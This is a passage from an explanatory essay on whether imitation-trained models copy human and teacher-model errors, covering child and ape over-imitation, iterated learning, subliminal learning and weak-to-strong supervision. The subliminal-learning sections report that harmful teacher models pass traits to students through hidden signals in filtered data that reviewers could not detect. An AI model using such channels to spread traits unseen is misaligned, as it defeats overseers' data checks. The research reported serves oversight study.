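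A further objection is that human brains also have an open-ended prediction task. They predict sensory input, and there is always room to predict it better. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict what enormous numbers of particle collisions would look like in their detectors. The difficulty of a model's prediction task therefore cannot show that it thinks differently from people. Any difference has to come from the data, the architecture and the limits on memory and computation. Yudkowsky accepted that perfect prediction is not harder in principle than perfect performance of the tasks humans evolved for, but said the aim had been to rebut the claim that a model trained on human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it.

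Limits on computation could even make models more humanlike, because reproducing the process behind a systematic human error might take less computation than predicting the error any other way. The same limits would not lead a model to predict people's random slips, which would take too much computation.

Reading times provide a partial test. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews research that uses models' next-word predictions to explain how long people spend on each word. In early studies, models that predicted the next word better also matched human reading times more closely. From around 2022, with more powerful models, this relationship reversed.

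Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. Models are much less surprised than human readers by a name such as Tupelo, the birthplace of Elvis Presley. When a passage repeats, models predict the second copy almost perfectly, which people can't do. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they take the table for the subject, while models make this kind of error much less often. Models also show little sign of difficulty with "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. In several studies, models matched human reading times better when researchers restricted the models' access to earlier words.

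This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict text without acquiring human memory limits. It does not show that imitation has failed, because the people being imitated are the writers. The model's loss depends on the word the writer chose, and readers who had forgotten where Presley was born did not affect the training text. A separate test is needed to see whether models copy the errors that writers do leave in their texts.

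### Copying the results of human thought

Levine (2025) proposes in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* that language models may have copied the results of human learning from text without acquiring the learning process that produced them. Levine describes this as "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains" to make a crude copy. This would explain the models' human-like abilities without assuming that people learn through a similarly simple method.

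Levine's main evidence is that models trained to predict video had not achieved the same results as language models, even though video shows the physical world more directly. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with Patel, Levine gave the example of a camera pointing out of a window. A model could learn to predict only the clouds and never get to the pedestrians, whereas people writing about the scene have already picked out what matters to them.

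This explanation makes the comparison with video less decisive. Text may be easier to learn from simply because it contains less irrelevant detail. If so, language models could still be learning about the world in much the way people do. The two accounts are compatible, since people left out that detail when they wrote the text.

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) makes the related argument that language contains abstractions cultures have developed over generations, and that a powerful enough learner, biological or artificial, can use them to reconstruct many of the concepts behind human thought. If people also get much of their understanding this way, Levine's contrast between copying minds and learning from the world is a matter of degree. People and models could then share errors that come from the concepts and associations in their language.

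### Predicted error patterns

The clearest test of these views would use pretrained models, because post-training can remove human errors or add new ones.

If Krueger is right, a capable model's decisions should differ from people's mainly by being less limited. The model should be less short-sighted than people, especially in decisions where the training data rarely show their short-sightedness. Adding records that do show it should cause the model to make the human errors again.

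Cohen and Hutter's reasoning implies that a capable model should make errors as often as people do and give the same wrong answers, and that this match should improve as models get better. A mismatch that persisted in familiar situations despite plentiful data would count against that reasoning. It would not refute their conclusion about extinction, because small differences between the model and people do not affect that conclusion.

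On Yudkowsky's view, a model's errors should depend on who seems to be writing. The same model might give an anchored estimate when the text looks like the record of a psychology experiment and the correct figure when it looks like an encyclopedia. The model's own mistakes should occur where text is easy to write but hard to predict, as with the prime factors, even if people made no error there. If models instead reproduce the process behind an error, they should also show anchoring in cases missing from the training data, such as when they give a rating after seeing an access code.

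If Levine's hypothesis is right, whether a model copies a human error depends mostly on the error's source. A model should learn the belief that suspicious patients draw peculiar eyes, because people have written it down. It should be less likely to underestimate how many words have *r* as their third letter, since that error seems to come from how people search their memories.

Yudkowsky and Levine both give reasons to expect fewer memory errors from models than from people, so Oh and Linzen's findings do not favour either view. Asking a model to predict which memory errors a particular person will make might distinguish the two views. A good enough predictor could work out the errors from what it knows about people, while a crude imitator would probably do well only on errors that someone has already described.

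## What children, apes and chains of learners copy

Children and apes also learn by watching people, and experimenters can show both the same short demonstration with a useless step in it. Children usually copy the useless step, while apes usually skip it if they can see that it does nothing.

### The puzzle box

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) used a box with a reward inside. A person poked a tool into a hole in the top, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out the reward. Poking the top hole was useless because a barrier kept the tool from reaching the tube that held the reward. One version of the box had opaque walls, and the other had clear walls that made the barrier visible.

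The participants were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 three- and four-year-olds from nurseries in Scotland. Each watched three demonstrations before the first attempt. Half began with the opaque box and half with the clear one, and then they swapped. The table gives the median share of tool insertions that went into the useless hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
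| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that began with the clear box mostly kept skipping the useless step with the opaque one, apparently because they had learned how the box worked. The children copied the step throughout. The percentages are rough because each row covers only six chimpanzees or eight children, but the gap between the species is large.

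Ignorance probably doesn't explain what the children did, since earlier experiments had found that children of this age can predict which changes to a device matter. No adult was watching them, either. The experimenter told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, which for them was a sticker, and then left the room.

The chimpanzees could get the food sooner by skipping the useless step, but an imitation learner would only raise its loss by leaving out a step that every demonstrator performs. A chimpanzee with the clear box is therefore more like a system trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting the food out.

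### Over-imitation

Psychologists call the copying of visibly unnecessary actions over-imitation. It also happens outside the laboratory. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes a study of people who did not know they were in an experiment. Of the 100 who saw someone demonstrate a puzzle box, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps, while only 18 of the 121 who saw no demonstration did anything similar. Children and adults did not differ significantly. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites other studies in which adults copied useless actions more faithfully than preschoolers did.

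Clay and Tennie, in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, point out that the chimpanzees in the original comparison were already good at using sticks, so the task could test whether they copied where the stick went but not whether they copied a movement. Clay and Tennie used gestures instead. Before opening a small box, the demonstrator either rubbed it with the back of one hand and then rotated that wrist in the air, or traced a cross on the lid and then ran a finger around the groove.

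Of 53 children aged three to five, 42 copied at least one gesture. None of the 19 children in a control group, who saw no gestures, made them. None of 46 bonobos copied a gesture, though they bit, pounded, kicked and shook the box to open it. The demonstrator stayed in the room this time, which may have encouraged the children to copy.

Researchers have also failed to find over-imitation in orangutans, and *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports no evidence so far that any ape copies actions that it can see are irrelevant. Dogs sometimes copy such actions. In *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, the dogs had to get a toy ball out of a bucket. Dogs that already knew the task copied a useless action about as often as dogs new to it, but they did so after reaching the ball rather than before, so they are unlikely to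 have thought the action was necessary.

Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies in *‘Over-imitation’* and found some support for both of the main explanations for over-imitation in children. One is that children assume any deliberate action must help to cause the result. In an experiment by Lyons and colleagues, an adult performed useless actions on an empty container. Five-year-olds copied them when a bridge connected that container to the one with the reward, but not when the bridge was broken.

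The other explanation is social. Nielsen and Blank had children watch one adult get a reward with useless actions and another get it without them. The children then copied whichever adult stayed in the room. Marsh and colleagues found that children who copied a useless action were more likely to call it silly afterwards. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that how much each motive matters depends on the situation. For example, children who first learned the efficient method performed useless actions no more often than children who had never seen them.

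Children also don't copy useless actions that look accidental, such as ones the demonstrator follows with "Oops", whereas behavioural cloning does not filter these out.

### The head-touch experiment

Infants may be selective too, although psychologists disagree about the reason. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult switching on a lamp with her forehead. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her do this with her hands free used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her do it while holding a blanket around herself. Gergely and colleagues called this rational imitation. They argued that the infants inferred that someone with free hands must have a good reason to use her head, while someone with full hands has no alternative.

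Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues replicated the difference in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012). Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and four of 14 did when they were not. But the researchers suspected that the odd sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket had distracted the infants from what she did with her head. So with another group, she wore the blanket during a five-minute warm-up to let the infants get used to it. Her hands were still full, yet 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch. This is hard to reconcile with rational imitation, because these infants had even more time to notice that she couldn't use her hands.

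The reverse test gave a less clear result. Beisert and colleagues placed red smiley faces on either side of an adult whose hands were free, and eight of 15 infants copied the head touch. That rate did not differ significantly from the rate in either of the original conditions.

Paulus and colleagues proposed instead that infants copy more readily when the adult's posture matches their own. Infants lean on the table with their hands when they touch the lamp with their heads, and so does an adult whose hands are free. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) argues that Paulus's results have other explanations. The warm-up experiment also counts against this account, because the adult's hands were holding the blanket.

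Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, did not find even the original difference. They tested 63 children in two studies, one in a laboratory and one at home or in day care. Nearly half copied the head touch, with no significant difference between children who could see the adult's hands and those who could not. Their experimenter, unlike Gergely's, did not pretend to be cold, so the children had less help understanding why the hands were covered.

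The difference is probably real under the original conditions, but the evidence that infants reason about the adult's choice is weak. They may copy one thing and not another simply because they noticed only one. Similarly, if a model fails to reproduce a human quirk, its inputs or architecture may have made the quirk hard to detect.

### Does faithful copying need a special bias?

Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, ask which inductive biases engineers would have to build into artificial agents to get such copying, and answer "very little". They propose that trial-and-error learning in the right environment can produce both instrumental imitation, which aims at a result, and ritual imitation, in which people do something a certain way because that is how it is done. For instance, if adults approve when a child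 performs a whole routine correctly, the child could learn to keep the useless steps without deliberating about them.

Some evidence on apes fits this proposal. Clay and Tennie note that the apes known to copy human actions have mostly had extensive training or a lot of experience living among people. But the proposal concerns what would be enough to produce faithful copying, so children might still have an inborn tendency to over-imitate even if an artificial agent could learn to do it without one.

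If Leibo and colleagues are right, a model without human-like biases will still copy people's useless actions when its training rewards faithful copying, as next-token prediction does.

### Iterated learning

In a single round of imitation, the result depends on both the demonstration and the learner's inductive bias, and their effects can be hard to separate. Repeating the process makes the bias easier to see. In iterated learning, each learner trains on the previous learner's output, roughly as languages pass from parents to children.

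Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed chains of Bayesian learners. Each learner starts with a prior p(h), the probability it gives to each rule h before seeing any data. It sees data d from the previous learner and computes the posterior p(h|d), the updated probability of each rule. It picks a rule at random according to these updated probabilities and uses that rule to produce data for the next learner.

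If all the learners have the same prior, the probability that a learner far down the chain has rule h is the prior probability p(h), whatever rule the first learner had.

To see why, suppose that the rules in one generation already occur with their prior probabilities. The data they produce then have the probabilities p(d) that a learner would expect from its prior. The probability that the next learner picks rule h′, summed over all possible data, is

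Σ p(h′|d) p(d) = p(h′)

so the next generation has the same distribution. As long as the data never completely rule out any hypothesis, the chain also approaches this distribution from any starting point.

Take two rules, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner sees one observation, either *a* or *b*. Rule A produces *a* 90% of the time, and rule B produces *b* 90% of the time. The posterior probability of A is then

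after *a*: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.973

after *b*: (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.308

A learner with rule A usually produces *a* but sometimes *b*, so the chance that the next learner also has A is

0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906

If the teacher has rule B, the chance that the next learner has A is

0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374

The chain settles when the probability of A, call it x, stays the same from one generation to the next:

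x = 0.906x + 0.374(1 − x)

This gives x = 0.8, the prior. If the first learner has rule B, the probability of A rises to 0.37, 0.57 and 0.68 over the next three generations and is very close to 0.8 by the tenth. So if B were a quirk that the learners were biased against, only about one late learner in five would have it, even though the first learner did.

More observations per generation slow the process but don't change where it ends. After five generations, the probability of A is 0.41 with three observations per generation and 0.77 with one.

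The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable rule instead of picking at random from the posterior. In the example, a learner would then choose A after *a* and B after *b*. Each rule would pass to the next generation 90% of the time, and the probability of A would settle at 0.5, with no trace of the bias. If the prior probability of A were above 0.9, a single *b* would not outweigh it, so every learner would choose A and B would disappear. The end of a chain can therefore hide a bias or exaggerate it, depending on how the learners choose.

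The theorem also assumes that each learner has one teacher and no other source of information. If learners have several teachers, or if their data depend partly on the world, the prior alone no longer determines the result.

### Chains of people and models

Experiments with people have broadly supported the theory. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), participants learned how one quantity depended on another, and each person's answers became the next person's training examples. The chains tended to end with a rising straight line, even when the first person had learned a different relationship. People apparently find a rising straight line the most natural relationship.

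Language experiments give a similar result. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, describe how languages that begin with an unrelated word for every meaning develop words with reusable parts as they pass from learner to learner. Each learner hears only some of the words and has to guess the rest. Guesses are more likely to be right when words share parts, so languages with reusable parts survive better.

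Some arbitrary details survive repeated copying. In *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains*, Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006) found that both chimpanzees and children passed on one way of opening a puzzle box, although another way also worked. Hoehl and colleagues report that chains of children have passed on useless actions too, more faithfully when the first child learned them in a playful setting. This is consistent with the theorem, since a habit that is easy to see and copy can last for many generations before the learners' bias has much effect.

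People in a chain can also learn from the world. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains improved at close to the rate of single players with unlimited lives. Because each player could test the advice against the game, errors did not simply accumulate.

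Few experiments have combined people and language models in this way. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs learned an invented vocabulary and then used it to communicate, with one partner naming an item and the other guessing it. People in the mixed pairs thought their partner was human. All three kinds of pair developed vocabularies that worked. The model pairs' vocabularies differed subtly from those of the human pairs, and the mixed pairs' vocabularies were closer to the human ones.

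That suggests a difference in inductive bias, and that interaction with a person can reduce its effects. However, the theorem does not apply directly, because the same two partners played repeated rounds and no new learner replaced either of them. The models also learned the words from their prompts, with no change to their weights, so the experiment concerns the biases of pretrained models, not untrained networks.

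Other experiments use longer chains for different purposes. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) varies whether people or models plan, write, review and revise a story, to find a good division of labour. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), only models pass the text along, and people judge the final version.

### Training once on a great deal of data

These chains magnify a small bias because each generation starts again from its prior and sees very little data. A language model trained once on the original human records can see enough data to overcome the same bias. Suppose a learner with a prior of 0.8 for rule A sees ten observations from a teacher with rule B, nine *b* and one *a*. The odds in favour of B are now about 10.8 million to one, so the bias that decided the outcome of the chain has almost no effect.

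The bias still matters for rare quirks, which are more like the single observation in the chain. But chains of people show only which rules people favour, and a neural network's bias may be different.

Experiments with chains of learners also make human-like behaviour in a model harder to interpret. The languages in its training text have passed through many generations of human learners, whose biases helped to shape them. A model with none of those biases could still learn these patterns from the text, just as someone could copy the straight line at the end of a chain without finding straight lines especially natural.

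## Experiments in which one model copies another

Using a model instead of people as the demonstrator lets researchers control which quirks are in the data and how much the demonstrator has in common with the model being trained, both of which they can only estimate for people. They give the demonstrator, or teacher, a quirk, train a student model on its output, and check whether the student has the quirk too. They can also choose a student that is a copy of the teacher, a related model or a completely different one.

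### Subliminal learning

A student model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) started with two copies of the same language model. They used a system prompt (background instructions for a whole conversation) to tell one copy, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that was not just numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the rest. The student was never given the system prompt, but after fine-tuning it named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

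According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

The effect also occurred with computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Harmful teachers produced harmful students, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and had language models search for the trait, but neither method reliably found it.

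The result depended on what the student had in common with the teacher, so it may not contradict the idea that models miss quirks that leave only faint traces in the data. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but had no such effect on a student built on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Transfer also usually failed between different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model). According to the *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, transfer requires the student and teacher to have the same base model or base models that behave similarly. The lists of numbers probably contained no message about owls that any model could learn from, since Qwen2.5 did not pick one up.

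### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out the core of the argument in a few lines.

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights. Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J δ_T. The student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, and its weights move by

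δ_S = η Jᵀ J δ_T

The inner product of the two moves is positive if they point in broadly the same direction:

δ_T · δ_S = η |J δ_T|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs the researchers use. The inner product is zero only if learning the trait did not change the outputs the student is copying. If the teacher learned the trait through one small step of gradient descent, the student's move also reduces the loss for the trait or leaves it unchanged.

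In a tiny network with two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, the strength of a trait is *a* and the output is the number 2*a* + *b*. Learning the trait raises the teacher's *a* by 0.1, so the teacher's output rises by 0.2. When a student with the same design copies that output with a step size of 0.1, its *a* rises by 0.04 and its *b* by 0.02, so it acquires some of the trait just by copying the number.

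If the student produces *b* − 2*a* instead, training lowers *a* by 0.04 to raise the student's number, so its trait moves in the wrong direction. The numbers in the training data are the same, but they relate differently to the trait in this network.

The theorem covers only one small step from the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* notes that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially once the teacher has moved far from that point. In a test with handwritten digits, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* found that weak alignment persisted throughout training.

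Cloud and colleagues introduced that test, which uses a small network with one output for each of the ten digits and some extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher is trained to recognise digits, but its extra outputs are not trained directly. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It can then recognise handwritten digits much better than chance, although its training included neither pictures of digits nor the teacher's answers about them.

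Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain that having more extra outputs helps because each one reveals part of how the teacher's internal processing has changed. With only a few, most of that change stays hidden from the student. Noise works better than real images because it exercises more of the network.

However, the student may not need to share all its starting weights. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, gave students new random weights in the hidden layers and kept only the output layers the same as the teacher's. With enough extra outputs, these students still learned to recognise digits. Some transfer occurred even when the student was a different type of network. But when the researchers randomised the layer that turns the network's internal representation into a digit, accuracy fell to chance. On this account, the student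 needs a compatible way of reading out what it has learned. It is unclear how well this carries over to language models, which use a single output layer for everything they write.

### How a preference passes between language models

Only a small part of the data seems to carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the rare places in a list where teachers with different traits would most likely choose different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss removed most of the transfer. Brockers and colleagues say that divergence tokens make up about 5% of the tokens.

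Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how such small differences could add up to a love of cats. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, shifts its behaviour in a particular way. The researchers compared the teacher's activity with and without the prompt about cats and took the average difference as the teacher's vector. During training, the student developed a similar vector.

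They then removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, but left the prompt in place. Students trained on these numbers showed almost none of the trait. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the student's trait-related behaviour. A single vector is also a compact way to account for thousands of slightly altered numbers, which fits the description-length condition for when a quirk is worth learning.

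This account also explains why some traits don't transfer even between copies of one model. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the original Qwen model did not make it favour the animal, and students did not pick up the preference either. Vectors also worked poorly across models. A vector from OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

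The student may not acquire a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that earlier experiments used only teachers that liked something, so the student might just have become more likely to mention that thing. Blank and colleagues note that a student with the cat trait never names cats as its least favourite animal, which is some evidence of a real preference.

### A fragile effect

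The training method strongly affects how well a preference transfers from one model to another. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a kind of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and learns a small set of additions to them. Its rank limits how complex the additions can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

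Blank and colleagues also got no transfer from full fine-tuning in three models. With LoRA, the trait transferred only when they used an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well but did not pass on the trait. They took this as a clue to the mechanism rather than a reason to dismiss the effect.

Later experiments have largely undermined the claim that the transfer of traits from teacher to student is an artefact of LoRA. With enough data and a learning rate tuned for each rank, students acquired the trait at every rank, and also under full fine-tuning, though this took hundreds of thousands of examples instead of the usual 10,000. Repeating a small dataset many times helped less than adding new examples.

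The effect also depends on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. With the same prompt at test time, the student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in 13%, compared with 9% for the untrained model. A student can learn a trait but show it mainly in situations that resemble its training. Similarly, a model trained on wheel records might learn to anchor on the wheel's number but not on an access code.

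Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that liking an animal is a very simple trait, but more complicated traits can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated data from a teacher that was good at the task. The best steering vector raised accuracy only to 48.8%, so a single vector does not explain everything that passes to the student. Every student in these experiments still performed worse than its teacher.

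Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a student sometimes develops a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. When each student becomes the teacher of the next, the trait usually fades or holds steady, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). In the few chains where it grew stronger, the models' writing got worse.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

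In subliminal learning, student models copy something that their training data do not appear to contain. In other experiments, the data contain many errors, and the student copies only some of them.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what might happen when people supervise models more capable than themselves, so they had small models supervise large ones. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for how well it could do. They then calculated

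gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly also scores 60%, so it recovers none of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the performance gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when the two models were close in size. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

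Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data the student should imitate its supervisor perfectly. The student's improvement over its supervisor therefore depends on limited training and on what the student already knows from pretraining.

The students did copy some errors. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its mistakes. But larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues relate this to earlier research on distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Stanton and colleagues, among others, had found that students often fail to match their teachers' predictions closely even when they are large enough to do so.

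The student tended to copy errors late in training. When it was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. This is not a practical method, because finding the best moment requires the correct answers. But the rise and fall in accuracy suggests that the student first learned the task and then began to learn its supervisor's errors.

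The size of this effect depends partly on the training method. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With this term, the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student and the smallest supervisor, and students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

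### Which errors students copy

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. In one set of experiments, the student was a simple classifier that worked from features extracted by a larger network. When the supervisor was the same sort of classifier with access to only some of the features, the student could reproduce its answers exactly and ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the errors came from flipping correct labels at random, the student did much better than its supervisor.

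They then combined the two by adding random flips to the answers of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Models trained to imitate people should similarly be more likely to copy widespread misconceptions than random slips.

Some systematic errors are easier to learn than others. In another experiment, the researchers put all the errors on the longest questions, and students learned to copy them much faster than the errors of a real supervisor. In the most extreme case, they added to each question a sentence stating the supervisor's answer. The student could then imitate its supervisor by repeating that answer, and it recovered only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

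Human errors may be among the easier ones for a model to copy. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, whereas their own student models may not have had any features that help predict a smaller model's mistakes. A student that ignores a small model's confusion about a chess position might easily learn a mistake that people have described many times.

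### The theory of filtered errors

A simple model shows how a student can copy part of an error. Suppose the student can represent only certain functions, and it fits its supervisor's labels as closely as those functions allow. Split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, e_in, and a part it cannot, e_out. If the two parts are at right angles and error means average squared error, then

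supervisor's error = |e_in|² + |e_out|²

student's error = |e_in|² + A

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student copies all of e_in and none of e_out, and it beats its supervisor when |e_out|² is larger than A.

If A is zero, the student's improvement is exactly the amount by which it fails to match its labels. This is a special case of a result by Charikar and colleagues, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises as

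student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is how much the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels, and ε is a leftover term that must be small for the result to be useful.

Li and Cai (2026) use the same reasoning in *Accuracy Is Not Value* to show that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how good its student will be. In their example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These figures would result, for instance, if the supervisor's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and A were 2. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it filters out the smaller part, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

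Li and Cai's proofs cover a class of linear learners. A large language model can represent a far wider range of functions, presumably including most human errors, and its inductive bias affects which of those errors it learns readily. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for simple models that a student can outperform its teacher if the student's regularisation, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, suits the task better than the teacher's. The student can also draw on its pretraining for difficult features that the teacher cannot represent. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that strong students should avoid excessive training because they eventually overfit to the supervisor's labels, which agrees with what Burns and colleagues saw.

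### Similar supervisors and students

If a student filters out errors that do not fit its own biases, it should gain most from a supervisor whose errors are unlike its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. Before training, they measured how much each pair's errors overlapped, adjusting for the overlap expected by chance.

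Students improved more on tasks where their errors were less like those of the model they copied. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, partly because similar models also tend to be close in accuracy. Similarity still predicted improvement after controlling for the difference in accuracy, but the correlation weakened to −0.35.

On average, the students were 75.1% accurate at first and 82.5% accurate after training, while the supervisors were 79.2% accurate. Goel and colleagues looked at the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student would have got right if it had trained on correct answers. The trained students answered 71.9% of these correctly. Each question had only two possible answers, so the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer to the other 28.1%.

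The students also learned from their supervisors' strengths. On questions that the supervisor got right and a student trained on correct answers got wrong, the supervisor's students were correct 42.2% of the time. However, students fell back on their earlier tendencies more often on new questions than on questions they had seen in training. So a student can reproduce its supervisor's labels on the training examples without applying the rule behind them to new questions.

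Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, a student model today may filter out less of another model's error than the students in these experiments did. Testing whether models' errors also resemble people's requires a separate, item-by-item comparison of model and human answers.

### Human-like effort in reasoning models

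A model can resemble people in its preferences and wrong answers, and also in how much effort it spends on each problem. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and this chain tends to be longer on problems that take people longer.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether student models inherit this pattern. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The students were six smaller models fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning. The researchers compared R1, and the six smaller models before and after fine-tuning, with human response times in arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgement.

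| Models | Correlation with human response times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six models before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| The same models after distillation | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students became more accurate and less like people. They matched the overall length of their teacher R1's reasoning but did not copy the way R1 distributed its effort. The correlation between the students' pattern of effort and R1's was 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the same models before distillation, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

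Hu and colleagues say that students lengthen their reasoning by a constant factor of about 2.44, regardless of how hard the problem is. A constant factor cannot explain the weaker match with people, because the researchers correlated the logarithm of length with the logarithm of response time, and multiplying every length by 2.44 would leave that correlation unchanged. The students must have lengthened their reasoning by a larger factor on some problems than on others, in a way that did not follow human difficulty. The figure of 2.44 comes from comparing models' average length per point of accuracy, so it is weak evidence about individual problems.

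The researchers attribute the loss to the training method. Reinforcement learning rewards a long chain of reasoning only if it leads to the right answer, while fine-tuning gives every copied word equal weight, whether it is part of a crucial step or padding. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not include small models trained by reinforcement learning, so the students' size could also be responsible. The two groups' lengths are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers counted only the marked reasoning section for the students but the whole response for the earlier models.

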